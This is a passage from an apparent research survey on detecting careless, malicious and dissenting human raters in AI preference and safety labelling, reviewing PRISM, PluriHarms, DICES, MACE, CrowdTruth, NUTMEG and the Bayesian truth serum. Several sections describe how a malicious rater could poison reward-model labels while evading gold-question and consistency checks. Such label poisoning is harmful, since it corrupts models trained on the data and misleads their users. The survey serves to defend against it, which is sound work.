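| Exploited reputation | One account or a coordinated group | A fall after a long good record, perhaps on only one topic |

*Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, reports that workers improved as they became familiar with the tasks. The workers Hata and colleagues followed sped up from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per check without becoming less accurate. Speeding up is therefore weak evidence that an experienced rater has become careless.

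The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) argues that attention changes as people work, and its model estimates how many tasks suit each worker. Hata and colleagues found no significant long-term fatigue, perhaps because people stopped when they were tired. But an average over months can hide a decline at the end of each session. Yin and Chen (2016) add, in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, that changes in pay can affect quality.

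New instructions can make careful raters look worse. Suppose a company starts asking raters to prefer shorter answers but doesn't update its gold questions, some of which still count a long response as correct. Raters who follow the new instructions will start failing those questions, while those who ignore them will keep passing. If many raters' scores fall at the same time, that is a good reason to check the instructions and gold questions before blaming anyone. Showing raters some earlier items again could also help determine whether the rater or the material has changed.

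Regular testing helps show when a rater's behavior changed, but gold questions are scarce. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) consider using them either to train a prediction model initially or to update it periodically. Spreading them out seems safer when a rater may change later.

### Whether distress changes preferences

In their audit framework, dated September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained mental strain may start to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference work itself or from other work, such as labelling violent material.

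They calculate how this could affect a reward model. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive response, its overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, so an even split would become 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't tested the hypothesis on data. Most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking. Their planned pilot study would measure the emotional style of responses from three versions of an open model to check whether the proposed measurements are reliable. It wouldn't examine any raters, so it wouldn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

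A direct test of whether distressing prompts change raters' preferences would need each rater's labels over time and a record of the material they had seen. If preferences drifted as exposure increased, even after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would support the hypothesis. If the effect is real, banning the affected raters would be a poor remedy, since their replacements would work under the same conditions.

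### Exploiting a good record

A malicious rater can work honestly until the company trusts him and then start lying. Scoring him by his lifetime average accuracy makes this easy. After 1,000 answers at 90% accuracy, he could give 125 wrong answers in a row before his score fell below 80%. After only 200 answers at the same accuracy, he could give 25. With a score based on the last 50 answers, he would typically fall below 80% after about six wrong answers, however long his record.

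Hata and colleagues suggest using fewer gold questions for workers with a good record, which saves money and is reasonable if honest people are as steady as their data suggests. But this gives a patient attacker a period with little supervision. A company could reduce the risk by still testing everyone occasionally, at unpredictable times. Qiu and colleagues asked workers to turn malicious, so their experiment doesn't show how often workers do this unprompted.

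A trusted rater who lies only occasionally is harder to detect. Suppose he normally agrees with the reference answers 75% of the time, then starts reversing his vote on one comparison in ten. His agreement falls only to 70%. A single test with a 5% false-flag rate would need about 480 scored labels to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, even if the company knew his normal rate exactly. If the company can score only one label in ten, he will have cast about 480 false votes by then.

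## Raters who contradict themselves: PRISM and PluriHarms

A company needs a standard to detect a fall in a rater's accuracy, usually gold questions or the majority's answers. An honest dissenter may score badly against either one from the first day. A self-consistency check compares raters only with themselves, so someone who always prefers the shorter answer will pass, even if few people share that preference.

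### Why the check looks fairer

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare this check with the more common practice of having an expert relabel some of a rater's items. In their model, the chance that the rater and the expert agree is

1/2 + ηc/2

Here η is again the share of items the rater rates carefully, and c measures how closely the rater's tastes match the expert's, from 1 for firm agreement to −1 for firm opposition. If the expert prefers the longer response 90% of the time and an honest dissenter prefers the shorter one 90% of the time, c is −0.64.

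| Items the dissenter treats carefully | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with the dissenter's own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 34% | 66% |
| All | 18% | 82% |

A dissenter who starts to read more carefully does worse on the expert check and better on the self-consistency check.

A self-consistency check can also need far fewer test items than an expert check when opinions are divided. If the rater and the expert each prefer response A 60% of the time, c is only 0.04. If careful raters match their own earlier choices 68% of the time, as they did in the small experiment that repeated items after three days, the expert check would need about 80 times as many items to measure effort equally well, by these formulas. This advantage assumes that each rater has a firmer view than the population. A rater who has a 60% chance of choosing A at every viewing would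 match their own earlier choice only 52% of the time, and the self-consistency check would lose its advantage.

### Similar prompts, different scores

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 participants, often on controversial topics, and links each rating to an anonymous rater ID. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets use scores out of 100, so neither test involves choosing between two responses.

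The researchers used software to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar those lists were. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts.

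| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater, but the 56.4% probably doesn't describe the 683 pairs above it. An earlier draft reported that only 27% of PRISM raters had any inconsistent pair, so the median would be zero. The 56.4% seems to come from a wider search in the paper's appendix, which found 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent.

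Another problem is that the search matched only the prompts, so a pair could contain two different answers to the same prompt. A rater who gives 90 to a good answer and 40 to a bad one hasn't contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had the same response text, and 44 had the same text from the same model. The wider search may have the same problem, because its inconsistency rate stays close to 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical.

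The 673 PluriHarms score pairs come from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by most of the 100 people. One researcher judged that three of the seven prompt pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In each of the other four, one prompt seemed more harmful, so different scores could be correct. Raters scored the seemingly milder prompt in these four pairs more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases.

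Wording mattered most for technical requests. Two prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 24% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs. One person gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. But the average score was also 15 points higher for the first prompt, which mentioned ignoring alarms, so some raters may have seen a real difference that the researcher didn't. A company that scored raters on reworded prompts would partly be testing whether they agree with its staff about which prompts are equivalent. Repeating the exact prompt avoids this, although raters may remember their first answer.

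### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that contradictions have several causes, which need different remedies. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on many policy issues, people's answers to the same question asked months apart were almost unrelated.

| Type of response | What it means | Example from PRISM | Suggested remedy | Cases |
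|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion but must give a score | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask the question more carefully | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the rater | 4 |
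| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it | 1 |

The 44 cases are the PRISM pairs in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model. The proportions are uncertain because the sample is small and because the researchers inferred each cause from the content, without asking the raters. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable view on such content. That criterion nearly guaranteed their finding that all 18 contradictions on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. The greeting in the table could also account for three of the 25 non-attitudes by itself, since three different scores make three pairs.

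Ghafouri and colleagues think inattention, the simplest explanation, is incomplete because contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. But a rater can read an attention check carefully and still rush through repetitive content such as greetings.

Whatever the cause, someone who gives the greeting 10 on one occasion and 100 on another may still have firm views about medical advice, so a company would learn more by repeating comparisons on which people are likely to have an opinion. Choices may also be more consistent than scores, since a rater can use the scale differently from day to day and still prefer the same response.

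### Removing the less consistent raters

To estimate what filtering would do, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency on PluriHarms, one that doesn't need matched pairs. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random selection of the rater's scores

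A ratio near 0 means the rater scored all the prompts in a theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

Less consistent raters judged content less harmful. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, and the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers simulated majority votes with five raters per prompt, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Removing the less consistent half of the pool changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

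This could be a correction, because careless raters scatter their scores, which pulls the average for a dangerous prompt down towards the middle of the scale, and removing these raters would undo that. But the filter could also select for one outlook, because the ratio favours people who condemn whole topics. As an example, two imaginary raters each score five prompts about weapons and five harmless prompts.

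| Rater | Weapons prompts | Harmless prompts | Average score | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0 each | 45 | 0 |
| Judges by detail | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 0 each | 25 | 0.88 |

The second rater may have read more closely, distinguishing a question about museum pieces from one about building a bomb. On this measure, that rater looks almost random and more lenient. A filter would keep the first rater and drop the second, raising the average harm score without improving accuracy.

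The existing data could help tell these explanations apart. If the less consistent raters are careless, they should score dangerous prompts lower than other people do and harmless prompts higher, whereas if they are just more permissive, they shouldn't score harmless prompts any higher. Ghafouri and colleagues compare only overall averages, so their results fit either explanation.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts, while keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. Some prompts are evidently so close to the threshold that losing either half of the raters can change the verdict. Removing a random half would show how many flips happen by chance. Removing half the raters is also much more drastic than banning a few bad ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering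 or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

In a test of whether a company could identify inconsistent raters in advance, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The filter is therefore unlikely to remove one demographic group in particular, although it clearly removes more lenient raters than strict ones.

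In their statistical model, about half of the variation that traits didn't explain came from the harm theme, and only about a tenth came from the individual rater. A single consistency score would therefore depend heavily on which topics a person judged, unless the company compared people on the same topics. The scores also spread out continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary.

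Repeating items is cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. But 20 repeats may be too few to judge raters fairly. If the company requires 14 matches out of 20, about 94% of random clickers will fail. Almost none of the careful raters who match themselves 90% of the time will fail, but 47% of those who match themselves only 68% of the time will.

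### Predicting a rater's other labels

A company can also look for contradictions without asking raters to label anything twice, by testing whether a rater's labels follow a pattern. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, showed a language model ten of a rater's labels and had it predict the rest. If the predictions had an F1 score below 0.45, they treated the rater as inconsistent and removed all of that person's labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false positives.

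They tried this on two sets of online comments that people had labelled as offensive or not. One was a sample of 20,000 comments from the Toxicity Ratings dataset. The other, VOICED, has 2,338 YouTube comments about American cable news, labelled by 726 raters. The filter removed about 30% of raters from the first and about 45% from the second.

The researchers compared it with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others. After each filter, a language model predicted the labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents as groups. The table gives the F1 scores.

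| Group | Toxicity Ratings: CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings: ARTICLE | VOICED: CrowdTruth | VOICED: ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

ARTICLE did better in every group, but the test favours it. The same language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, both chose which raters to remove and predicted the labels of those who remained. Removing raters whose labels the model can't predict should make the remaining labels easier for it to predict, whether or not those raters were careless.

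The two filters often flagged different raters. On Toxicity Ratings, both flagged the same 458 raters, CrowdTruth alone flagged another 666, and ARTICLE alone flagged another 841. The 666 disagreed with other people, but a model could predict their labels, as it could for someone who dissents consistently. That group could also include spammers, since a rater who calls every comment offensive is easy to predict.

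An honest rater can fail this check for several reasons. Each person in the Toxicity Ratings sample labelled only 20 comments, and ten of those served as examples, which left only ten labels for the model to predict. Whether a rater fails also depends on which model is used. When Dutta and colleagues used different models to flag the lowest-scoring half of raters, any two models agreed on about 75–80% of the people they flagged, compared with 50% expected by chance. An unusual but coherent view may also be hard to infer from ten examples, especially for a model trained mostly on more common views. Democrats generally had the highest retention rates, which could mean that they were more consistent or just that their labels were easier to predict. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency.

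The method could still be useful where a company can't ask for repeats, as in the chatbot setting that Cai and Li study.

### Paying for consistency

A company can use these checks to set pay as well as to exclude raters. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model a rater who decides how much care to take, knowing that care takes effort and that the company can't observe it directly. The company can pay a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a test, or make pay rise steadily with the test score. The test can use repeated items or an expert's labels. In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues extend the fixed-bonus analysis to a wider range of tests.

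Under a fixed bonus, a rater who passes the test comfortably can save effort by easing off until they only just pass, and close to the pass mark even a long test often gives the wrong result. If the rater's effort never changed, the chance of a wrong result would fall exponentially as the company added test items, and the bonus would soon work almost perfectly.

Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe effort directly. With n test items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a fixed bonus and to 1/n with steadily rising pay. Going from 100 test items to 1,000 cuts the shortfall by a factor of about four with the bonus and ten with rising pay. Under their assumptions, they prove that no payment scheme can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than 1/n.

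The shortfall also depends on how consistent careful raters are. For someone who is careful on 90% of items, the formula for rising pay requires about 16 times as many repeated items to achieve the same result if careful judgments match 68% of the time instead of 95%. The evidence for these schemes is mainly mathematical. The gold-question paper's experiment with 90 raters compared two kinds of test question, so it doesn't show how much a bonus changes people's effort.

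The theory also assumes that a careless rater chooses at random. When raters are paid for consistency, a lazy rater does better by following a simple rule. Someone who always clicks on the left will match every earlier choice if the company repeats items with the responses in the same order. Swapping the responses exposes this rater, who will then contradict every earlier choice. But a rater who always picks the longer response will pass either way without reading either one. Gold questions on which the shorter response is clearly correct would catch that rater.

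### A saboteur with a rule

A malicious rater can also follow a rule. If he always votes for the response more favorable to a particular company, he will make the same choice whenever an item returns, even if it is reworded or months have passed. Liu and colleagues didn't design their model for this case, since they assume that raters save effort and don't intend harm. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a consistency check also can't detect someone who understands "helpful" differently from the company collecting the ratings but applies that meaning consistently.

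Consistency scores can increase a saboteur's influence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each rater's labels by reliability when training a reward model. If reliability is the share of repeated items on which a rater's choices match, a saboteur who matches 100% of the time would count about one and a half times as much as an honest rater who matches 68% of the time. A company can avoid this by using consistency only as a minimum standard and weighting everyone who meets it equally. Random clickers would still fail, but the saboteur's labels would keep their full weight until gold questions or other evidence exposed him.

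## Honest dissenters removed as spammers

Even an accurate test can flag more honest raters than malicious ones, because most raters are honest. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 raters are malicious, and its test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The company will flag 18 malicious raters and 49 honest ones, so 73% of the flags are false.

| Malicious raters per 1,000 | Malicious raters flagged | Honest raters flagged | False flags |
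|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 50 | 45 | 47 or 48 | 51% |
| 150 | 135 | 42 or 43 | 24% |

With 20 malicious raters, most of the company's flags will be correct only if its false-flag rate is below about 1.8%. The company could also give the 67 flagged people a second test. With the same error rates, that would leave about 16 malicious raters and two or three honest ones, if honest raters who failed once were no more likely than other honest raters to fail again. But if both tests measure agreement with the majority, honest dissenters will tend to fail both for the same reason.

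An average false-positive rate of 5% can also hide a much higher rate among dissenters. Suppose the 980 honest raters include 100 dissenters, and the test flags 30% of the dissenters and 2.2% of the rest. It flags 49 honest raters in total, or 5%.

### Two datasets with known spammers

To measure false flags on real data, researchers need a dataset that labels the spammers and keeps their answers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues used two such datasets to test which annotators three common filters would remove.

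DICES-350, from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A pool of 123 Americans judged every conversation, and the researchers combined each person's detailed answers into a rating of safe, unsafe or unsure. They then flagged 19 raters for low-quality work, for example because they had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

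The other dataset is a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences on the site, which Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) describe in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. They looked for spam by reading the workers' free-text answers. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 questions with seven-point answer scales and counted 40 of the 207 respondents as spammers. Many of the survey's questions ask for personal opinions, so an unusual answer doesn't indicate an error.

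Each filter scores and ranks the raters, then marks the lowest-scoring ones as spammers. The researchers varied how many raters each filter removed and included a filter that assigned random scores for comparison.

### How the three scores work

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) designed MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) to deal with workers who choose bad labels to maximise their pay. MACE assumes that each item has one true answer, which a rater gives with probability θ, the rater's competence. Otherwise the rater "spams" by picking an answer according to personal habit.

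Suppose a rater has a competence of 0.6 and says "safe" 90% of the time when spamming. The rater will label a safe conversation correctly with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96%, and an unsafe one correctly with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64%. Like the iterative procedure for the one-coin model, MACE estimates all these values from the labels alone. Hovy and colleagues report that it performs well even under adversarial conditions.

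But the model treats every departure from the true answer as spam. Suppose an honest dissenter disagrees with the estimated truth on 30% of two-choice items, equally often in each direction. The dissenter's best-fitting competence is 0.4, the same as for someone who reads 40% of the items and flips a coin on the rest.

CrowdTruth, the agreement score that Dutta and colleagues compared with ARTICLE, multiplies two averages. The first measures how closely a rater's answers match each other rater's answers, and the second measures how closely they match all the other raters' answers combined. If six of nine other raters say "safe" and three say "unsafe", the similarity to the combined answer is 6/√(6² + 3²) = 0.89 for a rater who says "safe" and 0.45 for one who says "unsafe". If all nine say "safe", it is 1 for a rater who says "safe" and 0 for one who says "unsafe".

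Disputed items count for less in both averages. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) explains that researchers shouldn't blame workers for ambiguous items, or treat items as ambiguous because of poor workers. The lower weight protects a rater who disagrees about something many people dispute, but not one who sees what a nearly unanimous majority has missed. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded language, which most raters may overlook but members of the targeted minority may recognise.

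The third filter calculates a rater's Cohen's kappa with every other rater and takes the average.

### Removing nobody was hard to beat

A company that removes nobody from DICES-350 classifies 104 of 123 raters correctly, or 85%, because it treats everyone as genuine and 104 of them are. On the Mechanical Turk survey, the figure is 167 of 207, or 81%. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine rater subtracts one, so a filter beats doing nothing only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. Removing five people from DICES-350, four of them spammers, would raise accuracy to 87%. Removing 19 at random would catch about three spammers and lower accuracy to about 74%.

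On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter did better than removing no one, so at every cutoff at least half of the people removed were genuine. On DICES, CrowdTruth quickly fell below the 85% baseline. MACE and average kappa beat the baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best when they removed 2–4%, or two to five people. At that level, they left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data.

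The filters also changed the average labels. Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average label after filtering with its average among genuine raters. On the Mechanical Turk survey, the difference changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of raters, then grew. On DICES, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. For example, suppose 35 of 104 genuine raters call a conversation unsafe. If a filter removes ten of those 35 and nobody else, the share calling it unsafe falls from 34% to 27%.

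They also measured entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers are evenly divided. Entropy generally fell as the three filters removed more people, and it fell most with CrowdTruth. Removing spammers who answer at random should also lower entropy, so the drift away from the genuine raters' average is better evidence of harm.

Fleisig and colleagues conclude that filters based on labels alone should remove fewer than 5% of raters. By contrast, *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) discarded 58% of its 1,149,144 judgments of computer-generated pictures of people wearing clothes. It dropped raters who failed simple test tasks, gave identical responses on over 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on over 60% of tasks.

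They then discarded questionnaires on which raters agreed too little, and average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550. As in the study of Brexit posts, that rise doesn't show how many of the people removed were spammers.

### Spammers who give the same answer every time

The filters struggled because most spammers' labels looked much like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, so they were less random than the genuine raters. This second finding is partly circular, because in DICES, where the pattern is clearest, Aroyo and colleagues flagged people partly for giving every conversation the same label. The first finding isn't circular, since flagging people for repetitive answers should, if anything, have made the spammers easier to recognise.

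Fleisig and colleagues then replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. Some answered at random, and others always gave the dataset's most common answer.

| Simulated spammers | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | All three filters beat doing nothing | All three filters beat doing nothing |
| Always the most common answer | MACE was perfect, the other two did worse than doing nothing | All three did worse than doing nothing |

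About 60% of the genuine ratings in DICES are "safe", so someone who always clicks "safe" agrees with most people on most conversations. MACE can still detect this clicker because it estimates that some conversations are unsafe, and the clicker never rates any of them that way. But on the survey, the most common answer was the same for most questions, so a clicker who always gave that answer matched MACE's estimated truth and looked highly competent.

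Kappa's failure is more puzzling. The formula gives someone who always chooses the same answer a kappa of zero with anyone whose answers vary, which should put that person near the bottom of the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the failure to the high agreement such spammers reach, but kappa is supposed to correct for that. When two people both choose the same answer as each other every time, kappa is zero divided by zero, so the result may depend on how the software handled those pairs.

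### How far the results apply to preference labels

The evidence is thin because Fleisig and colleagues could use only these two of the 22 datasets they considered. Many of the others, including the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2, had no known spammers. For several more, the researchers who collected the data had lost the spammers' answers or had removed only one person. Nobody seems to have run this test on preference labels from real spammers.

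"Spammer" here also means someone who failed data-quality checks, and those checks can be wrong. Neither dataset identifies anyone who was trying to change a model, so the experiment measures how well the filters find lazy annotators rather than malicious ones.

The checks on DICES also removed some groups more than others. Comparing the pool before and after shows that they excluded 14 of 61 men but only five of 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. Chance or real differences in effort could explain some of that, but the checks still partly undid the demographic balance that Aroyo and colleagues had recruited for. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers, lists seven of them under the heading "post-hoc filtering as diversity-washing", which presumably refers to recruiting a varied pool and then filtering out the variety.

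A strict rater and a lenient one may disagree about whether a conversation is safe even if they would rank all 350 conversations in the same order. Their different thresholds don't matter when they choose between two responses. In simulations, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) found that pairwise comparisons were usually more accurate than majority votes on single items and withstood spam better. But their paper, *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, defines the truth as the population's average view, so a dissenter's sincere judgment still counts as error, as it does when Jagabathula and colleagues treat majority opinion as truth.

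Fixed-answer spam also looks different in comparisons. If the company shuffles the two responses, a spammer who always clicks left is choosing at random, and the filters handled random spam best. If most people prefer longer answers, a spammer who always picks the longer response is more like the clicker who always says "safe".

### Careful raters who still disagree

Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence to the labels, such as test questions and the time people spend, but time is hard to interpret. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of workers said that when a task has a minimum time, they do other things until it has passed, and 22.4% said that an employer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. These figures are self-reported. Even a mistaken rejection stays on a worker's record and can keep them from getting future jobs.

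A rater's score on test questions depends on whose answers count as right. In DICES, safety experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A rater who always matched the crowd would therefore score only 66% against the experts, while a dissenter who saw more danger than the crowd might do better. Test questions are fairer when they cover only clear cases.

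In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), nine people labelled Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not, with three native speakers each for the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan dialects. They scored between 95.3% and 100% on clear, hidden gold questions, and on average matched their own earlier labels on 93.4% of repeated comments. Yet the three people labelling a comment disagreed on 34.1% of comments, so two raters gave the same label about 77% of the time, well below the rate at which raters matched their own labels.

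One Moroccan rater called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. A company that looked only at agreement might have dropped a rater, but Bazaid and Zubiaga kept all nine because each had passed both checks. The study shows that careful, consistent raters can disagree about a third of the material, but its nine raters were too few and too carefully selected to show how common such disagreement is.

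However, Bazaid and Zubiaga had already excluded some dissent at recruitment. In a first pilot, they required only that participants live in the right country, and some participants' labels diverged markedly from the rest. They then also required participants to have been born there and to hold its nationality. Rules like these make sense if the aim is to record how one community judges its own comments, but they can exclude dissenters without those exclusions being counted as false flags.

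### Judging raters within their own group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by letting each subgroup of raters have its own true answer. Suppose three men call an email polite and three women call it impolite. MACE infers a single true answer, so it has to treat three of the six labels as spam. NUTMEG can infer that the email is polite to men and impolite to women, so it doesn't lower anyone's estimated competence. If a fourth woman calls the email polite, NUTMEG will probably treat her label as spam, because it assumes that all the women share one true answer.

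Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, 20% of them from a minority subgroup. Each of 500 two-choice items received five labels, or about 17 labels per rater. The researchers varied how often the two subgroups disagreed and raised the average rate of spamming from 0% to 25%.

Across these simulations, NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the subgroups disagreed on more items, MACE and four other standard methods grew less accurate about the minority's answers, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both subgroups. NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by 4.22% on average as spam rose to 25%. It also overestimated disagreement when the subgroups nearly always agreed, so it probably counted some spam as a minority view.

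The simulation suits the model well because honest members of a subgroup never disagree with each other and spammers answer at random. The DICES and Mechanical Turk results suggest that random spam is easier to find than real spam. NUTMEG can in principle learn that a rater always gives the same answer, but so can MACE, and MACE missed such raters on the survey.

Small groups need many more labels. In another simulation, a subgroup with 30% of the raters needed five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy, while one with 10% needed more than 15. With five labels per item and raters assigned at random, about 59% of items get no label from a 10% subgroup. With one label per comparison, as in much preference data, 90% get none. A company could assign more comparisons to raters in the small group, but only if it knows who they are.

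Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how each demographic group would judge the politeness or offensiveness of text. Training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions of politeness judgments than training on the alternatives, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. They interpret this as a sign that the groups didn't disagree systematically about what was offensive. These experiments measure how well the classifiers predict labels, so they don't show how many genuine raters NUTMEG would mistake for spammers.

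NUTMEG also needs each rater's subgroup, and people don't always answer such questions truthfully. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52.0% of workers said that questions about age make them answer untruthfully, 41.5% said the same about gender and 32.2% about education. A rater who gives the wrong group will be judged against the views of a group they don't belong to. If several malicious raters claimed to belong to the same small group and gave the same false answers, NUTMEG could treat those answers as the group's true view and rate the attackers as highly competent.

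A company could group raters by their labels instead of asking them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree with each other and trains a model on each group. Its models predicted subjective labels better than ones trained on majority votes or on each person separately. But spammers who all click the same answer also agree with each other, so they could form a group that looks like people with a shared opinion. Ivey and colleagues mention this kind of grouping as an option for NUTMEG but haven't tested it.

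### Paying for answers that are more common than predicted

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, tries to make honesty pay instead of identifying dishonest people. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln(actual share who gave it / geometric mean of the shares people predicted)

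An answer gets a positive score if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method assumes that people who hold a view think it is more common than other people do. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) gives Prelec's example of someone who has had more than 20 recent sexual partners but lies about it. That person would probably still assume that such behaviour is more common than other people think. Someone with a minority taste therefore expects others to underestimate it, and expects an honest answer to be more common than predicted.

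Suppose everyone believes that either 20% or 40% of people prefer the shorter of two responses, and initially considers both equally likely. Someone who prefers the shorter response treats their own taste as evidence for 40%, and by Bayes' rule predicts that 33% of people share it. Someone who prefers the longer response predicts that 29% of people prefer the shorter one.

If the actual share is 40%, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 30.4%, and the score for answering "shorter" is ln(0.40/0.304) = 0.27. The last two columns show the average score each person expects.

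| Answer | Score if 20% prefer shorter | Score if 40% prefer shorter | Expected by someone who prefers shorter | Expected by someone who prefers longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | −0.39 | +0.27 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Longer | +0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | +0.01 |

The person who prefers the shorter response thinks 40% is twice as likely as 20%, so their expected score for reporting that preference is (2/3) × 0.27 − (1/3) × 0.39 = 0.05. Pretending to prefer the longer one would give −0.06. Both people expect to do better by telling the truth, even though the one who prefers the shorter response believes two-thirds of people disagree.

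Prelec's guarantee requires a large number of people who start with the same beliefs, update them correctly, expect everyone else to be honest, and care about their scores. Paying by score would give a spammer a reason to read the responses, but a malicious rater might accept lower pay in order to change a model.

The scores are also noisy, which would make them unreliable for deciding whom to ban. If every question were like this one, a company would need about 100 independent questions to catch 80% of random clickers while wrongly flagging 5% of honest raters. Each question would also need many raters, but preference datasets often have only one per comparison.

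The scores could also penalise honest dissenters. If only 20% of people turn out to prefer the shorter response, everyone who honestly reported that preference scores −0.39, while everyone in the majority scores +0.13. These penalties average out if people share accurate beliefs about how common each preference is. But if people regularly overestimate how common a minority preference is, those who hold it will keep scoring badly even when they answer honestly.

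### A rater whose view fits no group

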